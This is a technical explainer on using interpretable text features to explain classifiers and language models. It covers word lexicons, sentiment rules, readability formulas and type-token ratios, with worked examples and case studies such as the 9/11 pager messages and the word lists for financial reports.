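# Inferring interpretable high-level features from text to explain the behaviour of language models and classifiers

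## What high-level text features are, and how they explain a model

A high-level text feature is a property of a whole text that a person can name and understand, such as its length, its politeness, its reading level or the anger it expresses. Researchers use these features to describe the behaviour of text models, such as spam filters, sentiment classifiers and large language models, which take in text and return a label, a score or more text. Most of these models are now neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a model produced a given output. But an analyst can run many texts through the model and look for consistent relationships between the texts' properties and the outputs. Annotating so many texts by hand would cost too much, so a program computes the properties from the raw text. The values it assigns are called inferred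 features.

### Two explanations of a toxicity classifier

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a comment contains insults, threats, obscenity or hate speech. In *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features*, Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2021) trained one on online comments, using an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word. It was 90% accurate, but it gave "Politician-1 is an awesome man" a toxicity of 0.17 and "Politician-1 is an intellectual" a toxicity of 0.89 (the paper hides the politician's surname). Neither sentence is toxic, and a reader can't tell from the scores alone why the classifier got the second one wrong.

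One kind of explanation marks the words in a single text that influenced its label. Ventura and colleagues examined a comment complaining about people who cry racism or sexism at any criticism, which the classifier had scored at 0.98. Deleting the comment's adjectives and nouns changed its label to clean. The influential words included "black man", "woman", "racist" and "fool". *Interpreto* (2025) describes a current library that offers the same kind of explanation and highlights whole words by default. Its worked example traces the label "joy" for one sentence mainly to the word "thrilled".

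Another kind of explanation describes the classifier's behaviour in general, such as "scores rise with anger words and fall with length" (an invented finding that will serve as a running example). It covers thousands of comments, and a reader can follow it without a list of highlighted words. Researchers call an explanation of one prediction local and an explanation of behaviour across many inputs global. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of interpretability research, Calderon and Reichart (2024) point out that a score for every word overwhelms readers as texts get longer, while explanations in terms of concepts suit global claims. Word scores can also change when someone merely paraphrases the text, according to the literature review in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026).

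Local explanations have the advantage that a person can inspect and validate a single prediction more easily than a claim about a hundred thousand comments. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language research tends to favour them because they are easier to check.

The main difficulty with the general statement is measurement. The word "fool" can be found directly in the comment, but somebody has to build a procedure that turns text into an anger score before the explanation can begin. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) orders explanation methods by how abstract they are and describes another difficulty: more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand, but they may reflect the model's behaviour less. An anger score can therefore fail because it does not track anger, or because the classifier does not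 respond to anger.

### The pipeline and its notation

Explanations of this sort go through four steps.

1. The analyst collects texts and records the explained model's output for each. A text is $x$ and the output is $f(x)$, here the toxicity score.
2. The analyst names the constructs, the properties worth knowing about. The true value of a construct for a text is $c(x)$, for example the anger that the comment expresses.
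3. A program computes an inferred feature $z(x)$ to stand for each construct. It may count the words that appear on a lexicon, a list of words sorted into categories, or it may put the question to a large language model.
4. The analyst links $z$ to $f$, either by fitting a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts $f(x)$ from the features, or by a test, such as rewriting texts so that one feature changes and running the explained model again.

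The distinction between $c$ and $z$ comes from the quantitative social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought it to computer science, where they found that people often treat a construct and the number that stands for it as the same thing. They begin with height. Even there someone must decide whether shoes and hair count, and every reading with a ruler is slightly off. They write the $n$th measurement as $\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$, true height plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. The same form fits text:

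$$z(x) = c(x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Errors are a problem when they do not average out in a larger sample. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. An analyst who treats those errors as random noise will get the height difference between men and women wrong. A word list that counts "killed" as an anger word would have the same problem with comments about war reporting, because its errors depend on the topic.

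The running example is therefore worded as "scores rise with anger words", a claim about $z$ that the data can support directly. Extending it to "scores rise with anger", a claim about $c$, requires separate evidence that the word count tracks anger.

### Reading a regression

The most common surrogate is a linear regression. It approximates the output as a weighted sum of the features:

$$f(x) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1(x) + \dots + \beta_k z_k(x)$$

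The fitting procedure usually chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the two sides. Each weight $\beta_j$ is a regression coefficient, the difference in predicted output between two texts that differ by one unit in feature $j$ and agree on all the others. If the coefficient for anger words is 0.04 and two comments are equally long, the one with an extra anger word gets a predicted toxicity score 0.04 higher.

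When the output is a yes or a no, a weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it can't serve as a probability. Logistic regression avoids this by setting the logarithm of the odds equal to the weighted sum. If $p$ is the probability of the label "toxic", the odds are $p/(1-p)$. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when the feature goes up by one unit. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, but the change in probability depends on the starting value. A comment with a probability of 0.20 (odds of 0.25) moves to about 0.33 (odds of 0.50), while a comment at 0.50 moves to about 0.67.

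The size of a coefficient depends on the feature's units. For example, the coefficient for text length measured in words is a hundred times smaller than the one for length measured in hundreds of words, so analysts usually put features on a common scale before ranking them. A single coefficient also can only describe a steady rise or a steady fall. *NotAI.AI* (2026) presents a detector of machine-written text in which an average word length below about 3.87 characters pushes towards the verdict "AI", and so does one above about 4.89. A straight line fitted to this pattern could be nearly flat, wrongly suggesting that word length hardly matters. Decision trees can capture the pattern because they split texts at thresholds.

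### Outputs, errors and disagreements with people

Features can explain three different quantities, and the answers need not agree.

The obvious quantity to explain is the model's output $f(x)$. An analyst may care more about the model's errors, in which case the quantity is whether $f(x)$ differs from a correct label. Ventura and colleagues examined such an error in a second model, a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. It labelled a favourable film review, "7 of 10", as negative with a probability of 0.99. Deleting both occurrences of "there" turned the label positive. This explains one mistake at the level of words. A feature-level study would collect all the mistakes and test, say, whether they are more common in long reviews or in reviews that mix praise and complaint.

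The third quantity is $f(x) - h(x)$, the gap between the model's score $f(x)$ and the score $h(x)$ that people give. Using it doesn't require assuming that the people are right. The gap matters for models that stand in for human judgement, such as reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicted human preference.

The features that matter can depend on which quantity the analyst chooses to explain. Suppose human raters also give an extra 0.04 for each anger word, but ignore length. If the analyst fits the same linear regression to the same texts, each coefficient for the gap (the classifier's score minus the raters' score) equals the classifier's coefficient minus the raters' coefficient. The anger coefficient is then zero, so anger helps explain the classifier's scores, but only length helps explain how they differ from the raters' scores.

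### Reliability, validity, fidelity and faithfulness

Two of these terms concern step 3 of the pipeline, the measurement, and two concern the explanation that comes out of step 4.

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same value for the same text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, follows Jacobs and Wallach in treating it as the stability of scores over repeated measurement. If a language model rates the politeness of an email as 4 out of 5 the first time and 2 out of 5 the second, the rating is unreliable. A word count is perfectly reliable, because counting the same text twice with the same program gives the same number.

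Validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is named after. A count of anger words gives the sentence "I was never angry with you" one point every time, so the score is reliable, but it is wrong because the sentence denies anger.

Fidelity is how well a surrogate reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes it as the surrogate's accuracy score, with the model's decisions as the target. If a decision tree built on anger and length agrees with the toxicity classifier on 920 of 1,000 comments, its fidelity is 92%. But if the classifier called 900 of those comments clean, a rule that always answers "clean" would reach 90%, only two points lower.

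Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the outputs, and high fidelity does not guarantee it. Suppose the classifier responds only to swear words. Angry comments contain more of them, so a surrogate built on anger will imitate the classifier quite well but still be wrong about what drives its outputs. An angry comment with no swear words would reveal the error, because the surrogate and the classifier would disagree on it.

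Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They argue that human approval can't establish faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This warning seems especially relevant to high-level features. People would expect a toxicity classifier's score to rise with anger, so that explanation would sound right even if it were false. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is practically unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

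### From model inputs to explanations

Before neural networks learned their own representations of text, high-level features were inputs that developers wrote by hand and gave to a classifier, whose weights they could then read. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) still takes this approach. It feeds 17 linguistic features to a logistic regression that predicts whether one text follows from another, and treats the coefficients as measures of each feature's importance.

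*Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) falls between this older use and the newer one. The researchers paired participants for ten rounds. In each round, an "expert" saw seven hotel reviews with their scores and sent one review, without its score, to a decision-maker, who chose the hotel or staying at home. The researchers described each review by 42 yes-or-no features, such as its topics, its length and the strength of its positive words. They wrote these features after reading the reviews, and trained a classifier to identify the topics of new reviews with 96% accuracy.

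With these features as inputs, their best network predicted 76.9% of individual choices, compared with 62.6% for the same network using BERT's representation of the reviews. Always guessing "hotel" would have scored 73.3%, so the gain over that baseline in plain accuracy was small. The gain was much larger on a measure that gives both choices equal weight (70.5 against 42.3 for always guessing "hotel"), because the network correctly predicted some of the refusals. The comparison with BERT is dated, since it used an early language model and training data from only 408 pairs of players.

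Apel and colleagues fitted tree-based models to the 42 features and ranked the features with SHAP, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among its inputs. The top four were very strong positive words, an explicit statement that there was nothing negative to report, complaints about the room, and negative words of medium strength. The trees predicted people's choices rather than the network's outputs, so the ranking describes the network only indirectly. As a further check, the researchers trained BERT to recognise the top-ranked features. The network's predictions of how often people chose the hotel were then more accurate than when BERT had learned randomly picked features. They add that SHAP finds correlations, so a high-ranking feature may merely accompany whatever persuades people.

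T-EBAnO, the method that Ventura and colleagues applied to the toxicity classifier a year later, needs no such features as inputs. It takes a finished model, deletes a group of words from a text (all the adjectives, one sentence, or a cluster of words with similar internal representations) and compares the probability of a class before the deletion, $P_o$, with the probability after it, $P_f$:

$$nPIR = \mathrm{softsign}\left(P_f\left(1-\tfrac{P_f}{P_o}\right) - P_o\left(1-\tfrac{P_o}{P_f}\right)\right)$$

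Softsign maps the result into the range from −1 to 1, and the researchers call an explanation informative if it scores at least 0.5. This threshold is lower than it may appear, since by this formula a fall from 0.98 to about 0.55 meets it without changing the label. Among 2,250 comments, T-EBAnO found an informative group of words for 99% of the toxic ones but only 15% of the clean ones. The researchers guess that no particular pattern of words makes a comment clean.

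They then added up each word's influence over all the comments. "Stupid" and "idiot" weighed heavily towards the toxic class, as they should, but so did "woman", "black", "gay" and the surnames of certain politicians, which partly explains the odd score for the "intellectual". This global explanation is useful, but its units are still words, so the reader has to infer the general category, "mentions of social groups", from the list. A high-level feature would make that category part of the analysis, so that someone could measure and test it.

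*Label Forensics* (2025) takes a classifier with undocumented labels, gathers sentences typical of each label, and prompts a language model for a short description such as "joy". A second model then checks what share of the sentences imply the description.

The approach is still a minority one in a large field. Calderon and Reichart, who used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers, note that methods that score parts of the input rarely map those parts to concepts. They also found that researchers outside language technology seldom use explanations of a model's internal components, which leaves room for explanations in everyday terms. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls concept-based explanation an "intense and fast-growing field" that few surveys cover. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the method as mapping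 the input to concepts, then predicting the class from those concepts with a linear classifier. The linear classifier is easy to read, but the mapping is often itself a neural network, as opaque as the model it helps to explain.

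## Counting words: lexical categories and affect scores

The simplest way to infer a feature such as anger is to count the words in a text that appear on a list. Anyone can look up the matched words and recompute the score by hand. The method is much older than machine learning. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, mention readers who examined hymns in the early 1600s for word choices that threatened a religious group, and a Harvard team compiling word lists for computers in the 1960s.

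### From a text to a score

The algorithm has three steps.

1. Tokenise: the program splits the text into words, or tokens, usually after removing capitals and punctuation.
2. Match: it looks up each token in the lexicon.
3. Aggregate: it combines the matches into one number for each category.

Even tokenising and matching involve choices that change the result. Loughran and McDonald, who measured the tone of American companies' annual reports, removed tables and exhibits before counting. The exhibits in most of the later reports include a standard certificate that contains the words "untrue", "omit", "weaknesses" and "fraud", whatever the state of the company. To match different forms of the same word, a program can strip off endings, but then "odds" counts as "odd" and "bitters" as "bitter". Loughran and McDonald listed the forms instead, which lengthened a list of 2,005 negative words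 to 4,187.

Suppose a text has $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, of which $m$ are in the lexicon $L$, and the lexicon gives word $w$ the score $a(w)$. Three common formulas for aggregating the matches are the share of words in a category, the mean score of the matched words, and a flag for whether any word matches.

$$\text{share}(x) = \frac{m}{n} \qquad \text{mean}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{w_i \in L} a(w_i) \qquad \text{flag}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m = 0 \end{cases}$$

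The sentence "I can't say I hate this city, but the critical delays are killing me" has 14 words. An invented anger lexicon scores "hate" at 0.9, "killing" at 0.8 and "critical" at 0.4. The share of anger words is 3/14, or 21%, their mean score is 2.1/3, or 0.70, and the flag is 1.

All three matches are wrong. The writer denies hating the city, "critical" means serious rather than disparaging, and "killing me" is an idiom for a nuisance. The writer seems annoyed, so a small anger score would be fair, but 21% is more than many abusive comments would get. "You people make me sick" has no matches, so its share and flag are 0. Its mean score is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

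The formulas can mislead even when every match is correct. The share depends on the rest of the text, so adding 14 neutral words would halve it to 11% even if the writer were just as angry. It is also unstable in short texts, since a single match in a five-word comment gives 20%. An analyst can use the plain count $m$ instead, as in the running example of a toxicity score that rises by 0.04 per anger word, but counts tend to grow with text length.

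The mean score has the opposite problem, because it ignores how many words matched. A thousand-word comment whose only matched word is "hate" gets 0.9, more than the sentence about the delays.

The flag is the most sensitive to length. If each word independently has a probability $p$ of being an anger word, a text of $n$ words gets a flag with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1%, this probability is 19% for a text of 21 words and 93% for one of 259 words.

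Those two lengths are the averages for tweets and for answers by language models in ABCDE, a dataset for research on emotion and society that Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025) present in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*. They computed 136 features, including emotion words, body parts, "thinking words", verb tenses and what writers disclose about themselves, for over 400 million texts. That total overstates the variety of the texts, because about 177 million of them are five-word fragments of English fiction from Google Books, and only 1.74 million of those are distinct.

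One of their comparisons uses a flag for body parts with a possessive, such as "my head". It ranks Reddit far above books. But a Reddit post has 118 words on average, and a book fragment has five. Dividing the share of flagged texts by the average length gives a rough correction:

| Source | Average words per text | Texts with a flag | Flagged texts per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 5 | 0.29% | 5.8 |
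| Twitter | 21 | 1.19% | 5.7 |
| Reddit | 118 | 8.16% | 6.9 |
| Blogs | 200 | 4.47% | 2.2 |
| AI-generated | 259 | 1.02% | 0.4 |

After correcting for length, the 28-fold difference between Reddit and books almost disappears. AI-generated text, which had looked similar to Twitter, has about a fourteenth of Twitter's rate. The corrected rates are too low for long texts, because a flag counts a post once even if it mentions five body parts, but accounting for this is unlikely to restore the original ranking. Wahle and colleagues let users choose the formula but recommend dividing counts by length when comparing texts of different lengths.

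### How lexicons are made

In the oldest approach, experts decide which words belong on the list. The best-known result is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a commercial program for studying psychology through language. *SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023) describes it as the lexicon that researchers generally regard as the gold standard. The 2015 version of LIWC sorts 6,548 words into 85 categories, of which 33 are grammatical and 52 cover topics such as emotions and social life. A word can belong to several categories, but LIWC doesn't record how strongly it belongs to each, so "annoyed" adds as much to an anger count as "hate".

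Expert lists can contain surprising entries. The body-part list in ABCDE, which Wahle and colleagues assembled from earlier lists, includes "digital", "manual" and "capital". All three can be anatomical adjectives, but "digital" in "my digital camera" does not refer to fingers. Their list of thinking words includes "project", "test" and "plan".

The NRC lexicons, named after the National Research Council Canada, compile ratings from large numbers of ordinary people. The affect lexicon gives each of 19,971 words a score from 0 to 1 for valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (powerless to powerful).

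Asking people for such numbers directly doesn't work very well, because one rater's 0.7 may be another's 0.5. Saif Mohammad, who created the lexicons, used best-worst scaling to avoid the problem. A rater sees four words and picks the one with the highest valence and the one with the lowest. This is an easy judgement, and it settles five of the six possible comparisons between the four words; only the order of the middle two stays open. After many such choices, the score of a word is

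$$s(w) = \frac{\text{times chosen as highest} - \text{times chosen as lowest}}{\text{times shown}}$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and is then easy to rescale to the range from 0 to 1. For example, a word that raters saw eight times and chose six times as the highest and never as the lowest gets 0.75, or 0.875 after rescaling.

Since this lexicon also scores everyday words, almost every text has matches, but the neutral words pull the averages towards the middle. In ABCDE, the average valence of human-written texts was mostly around 0.60 to 0.65 in every medium. Wahle and colleagues therefore also count the words that score at least 0.66 or at most 0.33.

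The number of categories is also a choice. The NRC lexicon for separate emotions covers eight, such as anger, fear and trust, and links 14,154 words to them. In *Mapping the Emotional and Social Dimensions of Language* (2026), Mohammad mentions studies suggesting that people can perceive 500 or 600 emotions.

Raters judge words in isolation, so a lexicon contains the associations each word typically has for those raters. Wahle and colleagues point out that the raters came largely from the United States and Europe, and that a fixed list doesn't reflect later changes in usage.

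A cheaper approach starts from a few seed words and lets a program find the rest. Empath, a general-purpose lexicon from 2016, uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network learns for each word by predicting which words occur near each other. Words used in similar surroundings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

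$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Empath expands each category by adding the words with the most similar embeddings. According to Lin and Morency, its default version has 194 categories and 16,159 words. A researcher can create a new category from a handful of seed words. But words that appear in similar contexts can have similar embeddings even when their meanings differ. "Love" and "hate" both fit into "I ___ this song", so the researcher should read the expanded list before using it.

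Researchers often combine several lexicons. In *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships* (2020), Choi, Aiello and colleagues trained decision trees to recognise qualities such as trust or conflict in messages. The trees took 343 interpretable features as input, 175 of them from LIWC and Empath.

### Rules for negation and emphasis

Some of the errors in the example sentence come from ignoring neighbouring words, and a few handwritten rules can repair part of the damage. VADER, a sentiment tool that Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014 for social media, is the most familiar program of this kind. Its lexicon grades words from −4 (most negative) to 4 (most positive), and its rules then adjust the grades:

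- An intensifier such as "very" just before a word moves the word's score 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" moves it towards zero by the same amount. The effect is a little weaker if another word stands in between.
- A negation among the three preceding words multiplies the score by −0.74. The factor is smaller than 1 because "not terrible" is weaker praise than "good".
- The word "but" halves the scores before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5, since people tend to put their main point last.

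The program adds up the adjusted scores and converts the sum $S$ to a value between −1 and 1 with the formula $S/\sqrt{S^2+15}$.

Suppose the lexicon gave "hate" −3, "critical" −1.5 and "killing" −3 (again invented values, with every other word neutral). In the sentence about the delays, "can't" is exactly three words before "hate", so the negation rule turns −3 into 2.22, and "but" halves that to 1.11. This is a reasonable reading of "I can't say I hate this city". But the scores for "critical" and "killing" are already wrong because they ignore word sense and idiom, and since both words follow "but", the rule increases the errors by changing the scores to −2.25 and −4.5. The sum is −5.64 and the final score is −0.82, close to the bottom of the scale. Without the rule for "but", the final score would have been −0.51.

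Negation rules also depend on the kind of text. Loughran and McDonald check the three words before a positive word for "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody", but they don't check before a negative word. They argue that companies often wrap bad news in positive language ("did not benefit") but hardly ever write "not downgraded". This is sensible for annual reports, but it would miss the negation in the example sentence, both because "hate" is a negative word and because "can't" is not one of the six words they look for.

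### Scoring categories from context

SenteCon, the method that Lin and Morency propose, keeps the categories of a lexicon but replaces the word count with embeddings of whole sentences. For a category $c$ with the words $s_1, \dots, s_m$, a language model $M$ turns each word into an embedding, and the average of these is the centroid of the category. The score of a new text $x$ is the similarity between its own embedding and the centroid:

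$$z_c(x) = \cos\left(M(x),\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} M(s_j)\right)$$

A variant called SenteCon+ takes a collection of texts from the domain of interest and averages the embeddings of all the sentences that contain a word from the category. Both versions can give "You people make me sick" a high anger score even though none of its words are in the anger category.

Lin and Morency had six people rate each of 100 lines from the television series *Friends* on the 52 topical categories of LIWC. SenteCon's scores correlated much more strongly with these ratings than LIWC's word counts did, and they also predicted other labels better. A simple linear model using LIWC's counts classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 68% accuracy, compared with 86.5% using SenteCon, 88% using SenteCon+ and 89.5% using the underlying language model (MPNet, from 2020).

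Lin and Morency then trained the language model further on the prediction task, and accuracy rose to about 93% both with and without the interpretable layer. They present this as interpretability without loss of performance. But in their own human study, after further training on the *Friends* dialogue, the scores agreed with the raters much less than plain word counts did, for reasons they could not identify. The scores were still labelled with names such as "anger" and "family" and still predicted well, but no longer measured what those names suggest. An analyst who wants to explain a classifier would do better with the version that had no further training, although its accuracy was lower.

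Context helps distinguish a word's senses. Lin and Morency compared the scores of five ambiguous words, including "bright" and "cool", in real sentences with the scores of synonyms for each meaning. All five words scored closer to synonyms of the intended meaning. The difference was small for "bright" (a similarity of 0.69 to the intended meaning and 0.61 to the wrong one) and larger for "cool" (0.42 and 0.29).

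It is less clear how well SenteCon+ handles negation. When it collects sentences for the anger category, it includes ones like "I am not angry". Lin and Morency expect this to do little harm, because negated sentences are a small minority and barely change the category's centroid, the average of its sentence embeddings. But a new text that denies anger could still score high for anger if its embedding is close to that centroid.

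SenteCon also loses an advantage of word counts, because a similarity of 0.42 cannot be traced to particular words. With a count of three anger words, a reader can look up the three words and see at once that "critical" should not be among them.

### Single texts and large collections

Wahle and colleagues knew of these weaknesses when they chose word counts for ABCDE. They accept that a trained model rates the anger in a single message more accurately than word counts do, but they consider the share of anger words a valid measure of whether anger on American Twitter has risen over a decade.

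A short calculation shows why both can be true. Averaged over all texts from period $t$, the inferred score is still the true value plus an error, $\bar{z}_t = \bar{c}_t + \bar{\epsilon}_t$. The change between two periods is then

$$\bar{z}_2 - \bar{z}_1 = (\bar{c}_2 - \bar{c}_1) + (\bar{\epsilon}_2 - \bar{\epsilon}_1)$$

When scores from two periods are compared, random errors average out within each period, and systematic errors cancel if they are equally large in both. For example, if harmless uses of "critical" inflate the anger score by the same amount every year, the trend is still correct even though each year's score is too high.

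As evidence, Wahle and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Teodorescu and Mohammad on emotion arcs, which are curves of average valence over time. For social media, arcs from word lists had correlations above 0.9 with arcs from the true labels, provided the researchers chose suitable settings, such as the length of the averaging window. They also cite a 2024 study by Öhman and colleagues, which used a lexicon adapted to literary language and found high agreement with human readers on the arcs of classic novels. Correlation measures whether two curves have the same shape, and it would not change if the lexicon put every value 0.2 too high. These results therefore support claims about rises and falls, but not about absolute values.

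This evidence is of limited use for explaining a toxicity classifier. A surrogate regression pairs each comment's anger score with its toxicity score, so it uses the single-text scores that Wahle and colleagues consider less accurate. Averaging helps only if the question is about averages, such as whether the classifier gives higher scores to forums with angrier language.

Large collections are no guarantee either, because the errors may change along with the thing that the researcher is studying.

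### The angry pager

In 2010 the psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff published a timeline of American emotions on 11 September 2001. They counted LIWC's words for sadness, anxiety and anger in the messages sent to more than 85,000 pagers that day. Sadness and anxiety showed no strong trend, but anger rose steadily from morning to night.

Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched the individual messages for the anger words. She found 16,624 of them in 280,074 messages, and 5,974 (35.9%) came from almost identical messages to a single pager. These were automated requests to reboot a machine, and each included the word "CRITICAL". Back and his colleagues had known that the data contained technical codes, and had tried to exclude them by counting only words that LIWC recognised, but those words included "critical".

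This error was serious because $\bar{\epsilon}_t$ in the equation above grew all afternoon. The first of the messages went out at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the computer was sending about 46 every five minutes. People were sending fewer and fewer messages, so by the end of the period the reboot requests made up about a sixth of the total. The correlation between the time of day and the number of anger words per message was 0.84 with this pager's messages included and 0.20 without them.

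After Pury removed the pager, messages still contained twice as many anger words after the first attack as before it (0.039 per message against 0.019), but the number no longer rose steadily over the rest of the day. Nearly two thirds of the anger words had come from elsewhere. Popular accounts tend to overstate the correction. For example, the textbook chapter *2.3.9 Dirty*, from Bit by Bit, attributes most of the apparently angry messages to the one pager and says the increase disappears completely without it.

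Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011) accepted the correction in *Automatic or the people?*. They conceded that the messages distorted the result for anger but maintained that the results for sadness and anxiety were unaffected, according to passages quoted in Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*.

Pury recommends reading samples of each keyword in context and looking for repeated false matches. This takes little work, since a few common words usually account for much of a score, and it would have quickly revealed the reboot messages.

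### Taxes, mines and negative words

Loughran and McDonald found an even larger share of wrong matches, and theirs were not caused by a faulty machine. Finance researchers had been measuring the pessimism of company documents with Harvard's list of negative words, which came from psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald applied the list to 50,115 annual reports from 1994 to 2008, about 2.5 billion words in total. They concluded that 73.8% of the matches, counting every occurrence, were words typically not negative in a financial document. This figure depends on their own judgement of which words are negative in business.

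The most frequent matches support that judgement. "Tax", "costs", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses" together made up more than a fifth of the "negative" words, and every company has to mention them. "Vice" usually came from "vice-president", and "board" from "board of directors".

Matches like these mostly add noise, but others depend on the company's business. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, the word "mine" made up over a quarter of the negative words, and "cancer" was among the ten most common negative words in reports from drug companies. The score therefore partly measures which industry a company belongs to.

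The two researchers wrote a new list by going through all words that occur in at least 5% of the reports and considering how companies use them. It has 2,337 negative words, only about half of which are on the Harvard list. The additions include "restated", "litigation" and "felony". To compare the lists, they looked at how a company's shares performed in the four days from the filing of its report. Shares did worse when the report contained more negative words from the new list, but there was no such pattern for the Harvard list.

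Share prices are a weak test of tone, though. The new list's correlation with returns was only −0.021, compared with −0.004 for Harvard's. The researchers also didn't ask people to rate the tone of the reports. The University of Notre Dame maintains the lists in the *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists*, which now also includes words that indicate how complex a company is.

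A less laborious remedy is to give common words less weight. Loughran and McDonald weight word $i$ in report $j$ by

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{1 + \log tf_{i,j}}{1 + \log a_j} \cdot \log\frac{N}{df_i}$$

where $tf_{i,j}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the report, $a_j$ adjusts for the report's length, $N$ is the number of reports and $df_i$ is the number of reports that contain the word. The logarithm in the numerator keeps a word that occurs a hundred times from counting a hundred times as much. The last factor shrinks words that occur almost everywhere. "Loss" appears in over 90% of the reports, so its factor is about 0.1 or less, whereas the rare word "aggravates" gets about 8.

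With these weights, the Harvard list and the new one generally led to similar results, because "tax" and "costs" hardly counted. The weights help less with words like "mine", which are confined to one industry. For a word that appears in only 5% of the reports, the last factor in the weight is 3.0, about sixty times that of a word in 95% of them, so the word can keep a strong influence on the score. If a model that rates company reports gave mining companies lower ratings, a regression on Harvard scores could wrongly suggest that the model penalises a negative tone.

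## Length, readability and formatting

A program can also describe a text without a lexicon, by counting its words, sentences, syllables or headings. This avoids having to decide whether a word like "mine" is negative. The counts also take very little computation and are the same every time, but they depend on rules that somebody has to write. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop will find two sentences in "Dr. Smith called". Chatbots usually format their text in Markdown, where a heading is a line that starts with #. Python comments also start with #, so a program that doesn't skip code will count them as headings.

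### Readability formulas

Readability formulas combine such counts into an estimate of how hard a text is to read. The best known are the Flesch reading ease score from 1948 and the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers developed for the US Navy in 1975. For a text with $W$ words, $S$ sentences and $Y$ syllables, they are

$$\text{ease} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{W}{S} - 84.6\,\frac{Y}{W} \qquad \text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{W}{S} + 11.8\,\frac{Y}{W} - 15.59$$

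A higher ease score means an easier text, with plain English at about 60 to 70. The grade is a year of American schooling.

A short definition from topology, a branch of mathematics, reads "The set is open. Each point in it has a ball round it in the set." It has 16 words in 2 sentences, and 17 syllables. The ease score is $206.835 - 1.015 \times 8 - 84.6 \times 1.0625 \approx 108.8$ and the grade is about 0.1, so a child starting school should be able to read it. By comparison, "Tomorrow my grandmother is visiting. She always brings bananas and strawberry yoghurt" has 12 words and 24 syllables, which gives an ease score of 31.5 and a grade of about 10.

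Both results are repeatable, but they are obviously wrong. The formulas measure the length of words and sentences, which tends to increase with difficulty in ordinary prose but isn't the same thing. Flesch worked with samples of 100 words, where oddities like these partly average out. Many online comments are no longer than the two examples, so an analyst who uses reading level to explain a toxicity classifier should expect errors of this size.

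A feature may predict how difficult a text is but have little to do with what makes it difficult. Imperial and Ong (2021), in *Under the Microscope*, examined models that assign Filipino children's texts to one of the first three school grades. Their best model, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), used 54 features and was 66% accurate on a dataset of 265 texts. Its most important feature was the number of words. However, the importance scores were so uncertain (0.102 ± 0.121 for word count, 0.096 ± 0.106 for sentence length) that the order of the top features means little. Longer texts don't necessarily have harder sentences. Presumably publishers give older children more to read, and a model that relies on this would underestimate the difficulty of a short, hard poem.

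### Vocabulary and grammar

The type-token ratio, a common measure of how varied a text's vocabulary is, is the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). In the topology example, the first sentence has 4 words, all different, so its ratio is 1. The whole passage has 12 different words out of 16, a ratio of 0.75, because "the", "set", "in" and "it" each occur twice.

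The ratio falls like this in almost any text, since a writer keeps needing the same common words. As a rule of thumb known as Heaps' law, a text of $n$ words contains about $V = Kn^b$ different words, with $b$ below 1. The type-token ratio is then

$$\frac{V}{n} = K n^{\,b-1}$$

which shrinks as $n$ grows. If $b$ is 0.7, a text ten times as long has half the ratio, even if the author's vocabulary is just as rich.

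In the Filipino data, the type-token ratio had the strongest correlation with grade of all 54 features, but oddly the correlation was negative (−0.34). This is probably because books for older children tend to be longer and the ratio falls as a text gets longer, rather than because their vocabulary is less varied.

The moving-average type-token ratio corrects for length by sliding a window of, say, 50 words along the text, computing the ratio inside each window and averaging the results. Because every window has the same length, the length of the text no longer matters, but the method doesn't work for texts shorter than the window. Another correction divides the logarithm of the number of types by the logarithm of the number of tokens. Imperial and Ong included this version too, and its correlation with grade was somewhat weaker (−0.27). It corrects fully only if $K$ is 1, so some effect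 of length may remain.

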